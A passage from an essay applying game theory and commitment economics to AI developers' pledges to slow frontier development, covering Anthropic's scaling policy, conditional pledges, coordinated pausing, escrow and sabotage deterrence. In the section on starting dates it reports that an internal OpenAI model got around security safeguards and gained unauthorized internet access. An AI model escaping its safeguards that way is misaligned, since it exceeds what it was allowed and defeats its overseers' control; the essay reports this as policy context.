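Anthropic can also rewrite the trigger. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. These steps make an override somewhat harder, because managers have to persuade the board and explain themselves in public, but they don't require consent from anyone the change would harm. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had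 always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it was binding itself irrevocably.

One remedy is to choose an event that is easier to recognize. Anthropic waits 14 days after training ends before it uses a new frontier model in AI research. People can agree on when 14 days have passed even if they dispute whether a model advances the frontier. Since the wait is short, a modest penalty for ending it early would also be enough to enforce it.

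A response this small may achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the new wait amounts to slowing to 85. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. For now Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it could end it without breaking a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei hopes to formalize the company's voluntary steps over time, but on 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, and that version doesn't mention the wait.

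### Automatic cuts that Congress could cancel

The American government has twice passed laws that used automatic penalties to force itself to borrow less. Both times, the penalty was a *sequester*, which the Congressional Research Service defines as the automatic cancellation of spending already enacted, mostly by cutting programs across the board. Congress could repeal either law whenever its members could agree to, so the two cases show what happens to an automatic response when its owner can switch it off.

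The first law, passed in 1985, set yearly deficit limits that would fall to zero by 1991. If official estimates put the deficit above the limit, the president had to order cuts. A first round, worth $11.7 billion, took effect in 1986. That summer the Supreme Court ruled that the official whose report determined the cuts could not have that role, because he answered to Congress. Congress fixed this in 1987 by giving the role to the president's budget office. It also relaxed the limits and put off the balanced budget until 1993. In 1990, facing much larger cuts, Congress turned to controls on spending and tax bills instead.

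The second law, the Budget Control Act of 2011, gave a committee of both parties until late that year to agree on reducing deficits by at least $1.2 trillion. If the committee failed, cuts to defence and other programs would begin on 2 January 2013. The cuts were meant to be unpleasant enough to make both parties compromise. They didn't compromise, and *Two Sequestrations*, by the American budget think tank CBPP, described the coming cuts as certain unless the president and Congress acted "to turn them off".

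Congress switched off part of the automatic spending cuts it had set up in 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* records that one law postponed the cuts until 1 March 2013 and cancelled the first two months' worth. The rest of that year's cuts, about $85 billion, went ahead. Another law raised the spending limits for 2014 and 2015. Both laws included measures to make up for the money. Congress loosened the limits again in later years, but it kept the automatic cuts to some programs that don't need yearly approval and eventually extended them through at least 2029.

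The 2011 trigger failed to force an agreement, but when the deadline passed, nobody could dispute that there wasn't one. The 1985 trigger depended on a deficit forecast. After 1987, the president's own staff made that forecast, and a president who wanted to avoid cuts had a reason to prefer an optimistic one. Anthropic is in a similar position when it decides whether it expects AI research to double in speed.

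Congress could have repealed the 2011 cuts at any time, but the House, the Senate and the president had to agree on what to do instead. The parties disagreed, so much of the penalty survived even though neither side liked it. The cuts were hard to cancel because they would happen if nobody did anything, and because people with conflicting aims had to cooperate to stop them. A developer could copy the default by keeping a model locked until someone approves its release. It would copy the conflict of aims only if approval required the agreement of people who had no stake in releasing the model.

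## What happens when each developer's pledge depends on the others?

A developer that won't hold back alone can still make a *conditional pledge*, a promise to hold back that applies only if named rivals do too. Suppose A and B each promise, "I will hold back if you do." Both keep their word if both hold back, but also if both race, because neither promised anything in case the other raced. A pledge is broken only if one developer races while the other holds back.

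The leading developers are roughly in this position. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would support a pause that everyone joined. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow down. According to Axios, they acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone. All of them can keep racing without contradicting anything they have said.

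Whether a penalty for breaking the pledge gets the developers out of this position depends on the game. Suppose the penalty is 2, so a developer that races while its rival holds gets 4 − 2 = 2. In the Chicken table, both developers now hold, because holding is the best move whatever the rival does. It gives 3 instead of 2 if the rival holds, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer facing a rival that races still does better by racing too, because it gets 2 instead of 1. Both racing is therefore still an equilibrium, and A should hold only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to hold. If the penalty is F, this minimum is 1/F, so a penalty of 10 lowers it to 10%, but no penalty lowers it to zero.

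Developers might want to add a threat to race if the other races. In Chicken, this restores the bad equilibrium, in which both race. If backing out of the threat also carries a penalty of 2, holding against a rival that races yields 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 from racing. A developer may need the threat against a rival that has promised nothing, but two developers with binding promises are better off without it.

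### Getting everyone to start

A starting date can help. Two developers might agree that from 1 March each will hold back until it learns that the other has raced. Each then begins by holding back unconditionally, as in a grim trigger. Each still has to trust the other to begin on that date, but a short first period limits what it can lose if the other doesn't.

Without a common date, companies may hold back at different times. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic announced its own delay in November and said that no incident had prompted it. If both had paused during the same weeks, neither would necessarily have lost ground to the other.

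A pledge is safer to sign if it takes effect only once a minimum number of developers have signed. Suppose two developers in the prisoner's dilemma can sign a contract that binds both to hold once both have signed. A developer that signs alone is still free to race and gets 2, as it would have without signing. If the other signs too, each gets 3, so signing can't hurt either of them.

With more developers, it matters how many must sign before a contract takes effect. Suppose there are four, and each gets 2 if all race and 3 if all hold. If three hold and one races, the three get 2.5 each and the racer gets 4. A contract that takes effect with three signatures leaves every developer better off than if all race, but each would prefer to be the one that stays out, so they may end up playing Chicken over who signs. A contract that needs all four signatures removes that temptation but lets any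 one of them block it.

Treaties have used both approaches. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries to take effect. It was still not in force in 2025 because the United States and several others had not ratified it.

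A third party could also start every developer's slowdown at the same time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay containing its conditional offer to slow down, argues that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The offer specifies none of these. OpenAI argued in the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A government order would also avoid the antitrust problems that rivals may face if they agree among themselves to slow down. But developers can keep racing while they wait for a government to act.

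### Commitments that can read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, describes another way out, at least in theory. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program reads the other's text before moving. Suppose both developers submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold. Otherwise, race." Both hold and get 3. A developer that submits anything else faces a rival that races, so it gets at most 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Chicken. Both holding is therefore an equilibrium, even though they play only once.

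The ordinary pledges allowed two outcomes because each depended on what the other developer *did*, and neither had acted yet. Tennenholtz's program instead depends on what the other developer has *committed to do*, which is already fixed when the program reads it.

This program is fragile, because a single extra space in the rival's text would start a race. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier one in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). It holds unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise predicts what the other program would do against it and does the same. Without the 5%, two such programs would keep predicting each other forever. As with the starting date, a small unconditional step is enough to begin, because the chain of predictions eventually reaches a program that simply holds, so both hold. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that always races gets 4 with probability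 5% and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.1, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, examines conditional commitments in two-player games. It shows that in any such game, suitable commitment devices can make any achievable combination of average payoffs an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure alone. This holds even though either player may decline to commit.

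In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer can guarantee itself 2 by racing. The theorem therefore covers the outcome in which both hold and get 3 each, but it also covers a lopsided deal in which a coin toss decides whether both hold or A races while B holds, giving A an average of 3.5 and B an average of 2. In Chicken, where a developer can guarantee itself only 1, even the outcome in which A gets 4 and B gets 1 qualifies. Conditional commitments can make many unfair bargains stable as well as a fair one, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing among them.

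These results assume that each player can read the other's commitment exactly, and that neither can replace their own after the other has read it. A company's safety policy meets neither condition. Rivals can read the policy, but they can't calculate what managers will decide when it calls for judgement, and the company can publish a new version. It is also hard for rivals to check what the company is actually doing.

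### Racing to commit first

If many bargains are possible, each side wants the one that suits it best. In Chicken, each developer therefore wants to be the first to bind itself to racing. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, an American AI forecaster, called this competition to commit first a *commitment race*.

Suppose each developer must choose tonight whether to commit to racing, without knowing what the other has chosen. If both wait, they negotiate a deal tomorrow worth 3 to each. If only one commits, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, both race and get 0. These are the payoffs in the original Chicken table, so the opportunity to commit only moves the same game to an earlier date.

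Each developer also has a reason not to look at what the other is doing, because if it learns that its rival is already bound, its best choice is to give way. By binding itself before it can find out, it may get the rival to give way instead. People in a commitment race therefore have an incentive to make their most important decisions early and with little information. Schelling's house buyer and seller, who post incompatible binding offers on the same day, lose their sale because each commits before learning of the other's offer.

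A long contract for computing power can have some of the same effect as a formal promise to race, which an AI company is unlikely to sign. The company has to pay whether or not it trains new models, so slowing down becomes more expensive. If several companies sign such contracts to keep up with one another, they may all find it harder to hold back later, even though none of them meant the contracts as a threat.

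### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that a sensible player needn't reward whoever commits first. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if they don't. One has bound himself to demand $6. The other thinks $5 each is fair, so she accepts with a probability slightly below five in six. His demand earns him just under $5 on average, slightly less than he would have got by asking for $5. If he demanded $9, she would accept with a probability slightly below five in nine. Yudkowsky was discussing very intelligent AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for people and companies.

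The policy costs her money whenever it fails to deter a demand for $6. If she always accepted that demand, she would get $4. If she refuses it one time in six, she averages about $3.33 against people who demand $6 no matter what. But people who respond to her policy will ask for only $5, leaving her $5. If everyone would demand $6 from someone who always gave in, her policy is better than giving in as long as fewer than 60% of them are already bound to that demand. But a commitment race encourages people to bind themselves before they learn about her policy.

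It also matters whether the two sides agree on what is fair. If one of two strangers dividing $10 sincerely believes that $6 is his fair share, he may keep demanding it, and about one deal in six will fail. AI developers have no division as obvious as an even split of $10. The leader may think a fair slowdown preserves its lead, while a developer that is behind may think the leader should wait for it to catch up.

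In Chicken, a developer that refuses an unfair demand has to race against a rival that has bound itself to race. The developer needn't refuse every time, just as a tripwire can deter a rival without being certain to work. If the crash is worth −8, refusing slightly more than one time in twelve is enough to make bullying unprofitable, but the developer's average payoff against a bound rival is then only about 0.25, compared with 1 if it always gave way. Since the developer would do better to give way once the rival is bound, it needs a commitment device to convince the rival that it would really refuse. Yudkowsky's policy can therefore work only for a developer that can already make its threats believable.

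### What companies have written about their rivals

Three leading developers have written conditions about competitors into their safety policies. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) lists three scenarios in an appendix. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a single provision, and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a looser one.

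| Clause | Condition | What follows | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | It need not delay |
| Anthropic: careful competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | It matches or exceeds their safety, and delays if necessary | It need not delay |
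| Anthropic: a better safeguard | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily delay | It need not act |
| OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its own safeguards, within limits | Its safeguards stay |
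| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | It may not adopt some of its own | No rule, so Google can decide either way |

Each company judges for itself whether the condition of its pledge holds. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment". One of its own employees, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy.

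The burden of proof can matter as much as the condition. Suppose sufficient evidence is available in only a quarter of the cases where a condition is true. Anthropic's first two clauses would then require a delay in only a quarter of the situations they describe, and OpenAI's clause would let it relax its safeguards in only a quarter of the situations it describes. Missing evidence therefore favours racing under Anthropic's clauses and caution under OpenAI's. But OpenAI's clause covers only lowering safeguards that exist for other reasons, so it never requires the company to slow down because a rival has.

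Anthropic's first two clauses also don't cover the situation in which people most fear a race, when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures, so neither clause requires it to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is not a commitment. If every developer adopted the clause about careful competitors, they could all satisfy it by being careful or by all being careless, just like the two developers who each promised to hold if the other did.

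Anthropic chose these conditions deliberately. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It gave up that promise because it worried about pausing alone, although it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to keep promises it wouldn't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

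OpenAI's provision partly protects against such a downward spiral. The company may relax its safeguards only if it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival that prompted it. Two developers that both followed this rule couldn't keep undercutting each other, since each would have to remain safer than the other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above those of a careless third developer.

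Anthropic's clause about better safeguards works in the opposite direction, because one developer can set it off by improving its own safety, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own account of his company's influence, but a recent example fits it. After Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt, though, and Anthropic's clause covers only improvements that it can make as cheaply as its competitor did.

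### Pledges with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can choose whether to make a pledge but face a penalty for breaking one. The model is much like the race that people ran for a £2 prize, in which unsafe moves were faster but could make the winner lose everything. In this model, though, developers gradually copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

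In the model, if unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is below about 33%, developers as a group do better with unsafe development. Above about 78%, they learn to develop safely without intervention. Between those figures, they would be better off if everyone developed safely, but they learn to develop unsafely.

Punishing all unsafe behaviour helps in the middle zone, but it can suppress useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle zone, but it would have to know how risky the technology was. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers decide whether to promise each other to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. Those who decline can take risks without punishment. A developer that accepts and then behaves unsafely can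 be slowed down by an outside institution or by the other developer, which also slows itself by punishing.

Some developers in the model promise to be safe only to exploit those who keep their word, so the pledge needs a sanction. Others keep their promises but leave punishment, which also harms the punisher, to someone else. Even so, Han and colleagues found that voluntary commitments with sanctions led to good results for the group in all three zones. In the middle zone, they also produced more safe behaviour than punishment without commitments. The agreement avoids the problem that ordinary conditional pledges have two possible outcomes, because it binds both developers at the same moment.

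The result is encouraging for pledges that carry a penalty, but less so for AI races that could end in catastrophe. As in the £2 race, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. A 30% chance of disaster can count as good for the group only because no one else is harmed. The modelled developers also learn from many races, whereas real companies may not get a second try at the one that matters. And a real developer has no obvious way to slow a rival that has cheated, so an institution would probably have to do it.

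### Pausing together after a failed test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to pause together. Under their proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses some of its research and development. When the other developers learn of the failure, they pause related work as well. They all then study the danger, add precautions, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

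Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause. They might all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Or a government could legally require them to pause.

This scheme avoids the circularity of "I will hold if you hold", because every developer responds to the same test result instead of waiting for the others to move. It also gives a developer less reason to hide a failed test. If it paused alone, its rivals would overtake it, but if they have to pause too, it keeps roughly the same place in the race.

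However, a false alarm at one developer now stops all of them. If each of four developers has an independent 5% chance a year of failing a test by mistake, the chance that a false alarm halts all four is about 19% a year. Developers with safe models may resent having to pause because another developer failed. A developer far behind the leader might even welcome failing a test itself, if it lost few sales and the pause stopped the leader from releasing a new model. A shared auditor could make it harder to hide a real failure or fake one, but only for the models that developers let it test.

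## How does a company differ from a state when it tries to bind itself?

Textbooks count the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling pointed out that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because nobody could hold it to its promises.

People who can't make an enforceable promise may be unable to reach a deal that both sides want. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve may want to free his victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to go to the police, but no court would enforce the promise. Schelling suggested that the victim could do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it if the victim talked.

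A state can write a promise into its own law, but it can also repeal that law, as Congress did when it cancelled some of its automatic spending cuts. A company can't repeal contract law, so if it refuses to pay a supplier, a judge it didn't appoint can seize the money. When someone can sue over a promise, a company therefore has a commitment device that a state lacks.

Schelling also listed reasons why a promise might not hold. The law may refuse to enforce it, as with agreements between competitors on prices, or the promiser may be too poor to pay damages. Even a rich AI developer can be too poor to pay for the damage it does, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. For example, a developer worth $50 billion might promise not to release a model that has an even chance of raising the company's value to $150 billion and an even chance of doing $500 billion of damage, which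 would bankrupt it. On average, the release would do far more harm than good. But the shareholders' stake would be worth an average of $75 billion if the company released the model, compared with $50 billion if it kept its promise.

Schelling imagined that the first driver to become fully and visibly insured would win every dispute over right of way, because he would have no reason to avoid a crash. Limited liability gives a developer some of the same protection, which makes its threat to race more believable and its promise to hold back less believable.

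### What companies lack

A state that catches a rival cheating can impose sanctions or send spies to damage the rival's project. A company that broke into a competitor's data centre would be committing a crime. It can sue, but only if the competitor has broken a legal obligation to it. Otherwise, the main lawful way for a company to punish a competitor for racing is to race harder itself, by cutting prices, hiring away staff or releasing better models.

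Companies also find it harder than states to pay for a rival's cooperation. If one country would lose more than another from a slowdown, the other can compensate it with aid or trade concessions. Schelling noted that a payment between competing firms might be evidence of illegal collusion, and that shareholders might misunderstand it. A leading developer that would lose the most from a slowdown may therefore have no lawful way to get compensation from the others.

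A company's ownership is also less stable. Governments change, but a state can't be bought the way a listed company can. A company's contracts survive a takeover, but a pledge that depends on its current managers may not, because the new owner can replace them.

Investors can signal what they want through the share price, without a takeover. If a pledge reduces a company's value by 10%, dropping it should raise the share price by about 11%, and managers who own shares will gain along with other shareholders. Some citizens also gain when a state breaks a commitment, but politicians seldom see that gain as quickly or as precisely.

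### Idle factories and aggressive managers

Ordinary companies can bind themselves without relying on a court. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can keep newcomers out by owning enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it stands idle until a newcomer arrives. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible.

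Consider a cement maker that earns 10 as the only seller in a region. If a newcomer arrives, the cement maker can share the market, which gives it 4 and the newcomer 2, or flood the market, which makes the newcomer lose 2. Flooding brings the cement maker 5, minus 4 for the second kiln it requires.

Without the kiln, the cement maker would get 5 − 4 = 1 by flooding the market and 4 by sharing it. It would share, so the newcomer would enter. If the cement maker has already built the kiln, it can't recover the 4 it spent, so it compares the 5 it would get from flooding with the 4 from sharing. The newcomer expects it to flood the market and stays away. The cement maker ends up with 10 − 4 = 6 and a kiln it never uses, which is better than the 4 it would have got by sharing.

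This works only if the cement maker can't easily get rid of the kiln. If it could sell the kiln for 2 after the newcomer arrived, it would get 6 by selling it and sharing the market but only 5 by flooding the market, so the newcomer would enter after all. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, emphasizes that an investment made beforehand helps the established firm if it changes what the newcomer thinks will happen after entry.

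Firms don't seem to build excess capacity very often to keep rivals out. In 38 chemical product industries, established firms rarely did so, and they invested in much the same way as newcomers. But capacity that a firm builds for another reason can still deter rivals.

A company can also bind itself through the managers it hires. John Vickers showed in 1985 that owners who want profit may earn more of it by hiring a manager who has a different goal. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd worked out what two competing owners would do if they could reward their managers for sales as well as profits.

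In an example calculated from their formulas, two firms make the same product at $30 a unit and sell it for $120 minus $1 for every unit they produce between them. If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 30 units and earns $900. If one owner instead bases its manager's pay one quarter on profit and three quarters on sales revenue, only a quarter of production costs count against that manager's pay, so he makes 45 units. The other manager knows this and cuts back to 22.5 units to limit the fall in price. The first firm then earns about $1,013 and the second about $506.

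The second owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best contract given the other's, profit counts for 40% in both contracts. Each firm makes 36 units and earns only $648. Both owners would prefer that they both go back to rewarding profit alone, but neither would gain by doing so first.

The result is different if the firms sell distinct products and compete by setting prices. When one firm charges more, it encourages its rival to charge more too, so each owner wants a less aggressive manager. Fershtman and Judd found that owners would penalize their managers for sales, and that both firms would earn more as a result.

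Whether an AI developer's owners would gain from a cautious chief executive depends on how rivals respond. Visible caution is a weakness if the race resembles a game of Chicken, but it reassures a rival if the race resembles a stag hunt. The owners could make the chief executive even more cautious by tying the executive's pay to a rival's profits, but Fershtman and Judd warn that this might be illegal because it would so clearly help the firms collude.

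### Contracts that are secret or easy to cancel

The owner who rewarded sales gained because the other manager knew about it. If the contract is secret, the owner can announce that it rewards sales and then reward profit instead. If the other firm believed the announcement and made only 22.5 units, a manager who maximized profit would make about 34 and earn the firm $1,139, more than the $1,013 it would get by doing what it announced. The other manager can work this out, so he ignores the announcement, and both firms earn $900 again.

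Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that an unobservable contract doesn't commit anyone if everyone knows that some contract would get the agent to do the job properly, and the owner and the agent have the same preferences about income and effort. Without these conditions, a secret contract may still have some effect. Publicly traded American companies must disclose how they pay their top executives, so rivals can see at least some of those executives' incentives.

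Even a public contract may not last. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, observe that courts don't usually interfere when everyone who signed a contract agrees to replace it. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) says that firms can easily undo a contract, unlike an investment, once doing so suits all the parties.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, asked whether a firm could deter a newcomer by signing a contract with its own workers. Suppose the cement maker, instead of building a kiln in advance, promises its workers 4 if it shares the market. Sharing would then leave it with nothing, while building a kiln and flooding the market would leave it with 1. The threat to flood the market looks credible until the newcomer arrives. Then the firm and its workers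 have 4 to divide if the firm shares the market, and only 1 if it doesn't. The firm can pay the workers 1.5 to cancel the contract and keep 2.5, which makes both better off. The newcomer foresees this and enters.

Dewatripont found that private information could sustain a contractual commitment that would collapse if everyone knew the facts. If the firm knows something about its costs or sales that the workers don't, the workers may suspect it of exaggerating its troubles and refuse to let it cut production.

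An AI developer that promises a friendly charity or its own investors that it will hold has the cement maker's problem, because both sides may later prefer to cancel the pledge. A pledge to a rival is harder to cancel. In the payoff tables for Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races while its rival holds gains 1 and the rival loses 2, so the developer's gain is too small to pay for the rival's permission. The rival is therefore a natural choice to enforce a promise to hold, if the law allows competitors to make such a contract.

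### A data centre commits its owner to race

A company can commit itself by spending on data centres. Rivals can see the buildings and read about the spending in company accounts, and much of the money is hard to recover, as with Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases.

In the Chicken table, a developer whose rival races gets 1 by holding and 0 by racing. Suppose the payoffs from racing already include a cost of 1.5 for computing power. If the developer buys that computing power under a contract it can't cancel, it pays the 1.5 even if it holds. Holding against a racing rival now gives it 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it would rather race. A rival that sees the contract has to hold. But if both developers sign such contracts, both race and get 0.

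The commitment is weaker if the developer can rent the computing power to someone else. If it could recover 1 of the 1.5, it would get 0.5 by holding, so it would give way again. A developer can also use its data centres to run existing models for customers, so it may be able to slow its research without leaving them idle.

A developer that slows down alone can rent its spare computing power to rivals that are still racing. If all the developers slow down together, they will all have spare computing power at once and the rent will fall. Each could therefore lose more on its data centres in a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone, even though a joint slowdown removes the danger of being overtaken.

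Debt also pushes a company toward racing. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* cites a 1986 argument by James Brander and Tracy Lewis that firms can use debt to commit themselves to aggressive competition. Shareholders keep what is left after the lenders are paid, so they get most of the gain if a risky project succeeds, while the lenders share the loss if it fails. A developer that borrows to build data centres may therefore become more willing to gamble, even if it borrowed only because it needed the money.

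### What could stand behind a pledge to hold

A developer that breaks a pledge to hold back may lose some of its reputation, but its assets don't usually lose value. Schelling described how parties can deliberately make something less valuable to support an agreement. Firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets might redesign their products so that they won't sell there. Two countries that don't want an island used for military purposes might make it useless.

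A developer could similarly fill its data centres with chips that run finished models well but are bad at training new ones. Rivals could see the purchase, and nobody could reverse it just by signing a document. But in part of modern training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the results, and these chips could handle the attempts. The developer could also rent better training chips. The purchase would therefore slow its training rather than stop it.

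A company could also back its pledge with money. Some companies already sell bonds whose interest rate rises if they miss an environmental target, typically by a quarter of a percentage point. On $100 billion of bonds, that is $250 million a year. The developer in the earlier tripwire example would gain $1 billion by skipping a ten-week halt, so a penalty that small wouldn't stop it. A rise of two percentage points would cost it $2 billion a year, enough to enforce the halt if the bonds had at least six months left to run. Many bondholders would be hard to buy off, for the same reason that Schelling's house buyer was safer betting with many people. But the developer might escape the penalty by repaying the bonds early.

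### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher way for states to hold one another back, a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state tries to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. Each state expects this, so none makes the attempt.

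The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. But a state may gain nothing by retaliating after a nuclear attack, whereas it may save itself by sabotaging a dangerous project. If it would want to sabotage the project anyway, announcing this is closer to a warning than a threat, and is credible with less support.

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison between threats of sabotage and nuclear deterrence, as did Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Critics doubt that a state could tell how close its rival was to a decisive lead, or be sure that sabotage would do more than delay the rival. A cyberattack or an air strike could also start a war.

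Sabotage, like a tripwire, can deter a rival without being certain to work, so uncertainty about its success doesn't defeat the proposal. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a state that expects an attack even if it holds back might hide or disperse its data centres, making its rivals still more nervous.

A company can't lawfully threaten to sabotage a developer that gets too far ahead, but a foreign government might make that threat, which would give the leading developer a reason to slow down before its rivals do. The leader would also have a reason to ask its own government for protection, which could turn a race between companies into one between states.

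### Promising not to use an advantage

A state could instead try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which would give them less reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja had argued that states can't trust each other in this way. Patell and Guest reply that a state might be able to build that trust, especially if its rivals are unsure whether AI could ever give it so much power.

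They see two obstacles. In the *power shift* problem, a penalty that seems enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. In the *type shift* problem, a state's intentions may change as power comes within reach or as new people take office.

Their paper sorts costly signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects the amount. The last column gives a possible equivalent for an AI developer.

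| Signal | When the state pays | A state's example | A developer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public vow that voters could punish it for breaking | A contract with damages for racing |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Delaying a model by six weeks |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | Paying for a large safety team |
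| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it returned if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party | A deposit that it forfeits by racing |

In Patell and Guest's model, a country can't show restraint through sunk or installment costs. Suppose a country would lose 5 in a preventive war, and an aggressive country would gain 20 if it avoided the war and later dominated its rivals. Spending 3 to look peaceful makes sense for a peaceful country, because losing 3 is better than losing 5, but it makes even more sense for an aggressive one, which ends up with 17. Since both kinds of country would spend the money, rivals learn nothing from seeing it spent.

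A deposit of 25 works better. The aggressive country would lose 5 overall by attacking and forfeiting its deposit, so it leaves its rivals alone. They still can't tell whether it is aggressive or peaceful, but they no longer need to know because it won't attack either way.

A developer that spends heavily on safety research has the same difficulty proving its sincerity, because an insincere developer would also want its rivals to relax. Delaying a model may be more informative than spending money, because a developer that is desperate to win loses the most from a long delay and is therefore less likely to imitate one. But a past delay doesn't stop anyone from racing later.

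### Deposits that grow with the prize

Patell and Guest discuss putting American assets in escrow, where an independent third party holds them and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. But if the assets come back on a fixed date, an aggressive country can wait until then to act. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips indefinitely in a place outside American control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the local government could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

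Having a third party hold the chips may suit companies better than states. A country with overwhelming military power might take its chips back by force, while a company that tried would have to deal with the police. Many developers already use computing power that belongs to someone else. But a cloud provider would lose a customer by cutting off a developer that broke its word, so it would be reluctant to do so unless it had something to gain or the law required it.

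A company can also address the power shift problem by pledging its own shares, which become more valuable if it wins the race. Suppose a developer agrees that, if it breaks its promise not to race, it will issue enough new shares to give a third party a fixed fraction of the company. If racing would raise the company's value by 10%, the existing shareholders would be worse off racing as long as the third party got more than about 9%. If racing would double the company's value, the third party would have to get more than half. In general, if racing multiplies the value by m, the fraction must exceed 1 − 1/m. This penalty can deter a developer from racing for a modest gain, but if racing would multiply the company's value by a hundred, the shareholders would have to give up more than 99% of the company.

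The third party also has to refuse to renegotiate. If racing would double the company's value and the agreed forfeit is 60%, the existing shareholders would be left with 80% of what they have now, so they wouldn't want to race. But they could offer the third party 25% to waive the rest, which would leave them with one and a half times what they have now. Like the cement maker's workers, the third party would be tempted to agree, because it would get a quarter of the more valuable company, whereas it gets nothing if the company doesn't race.

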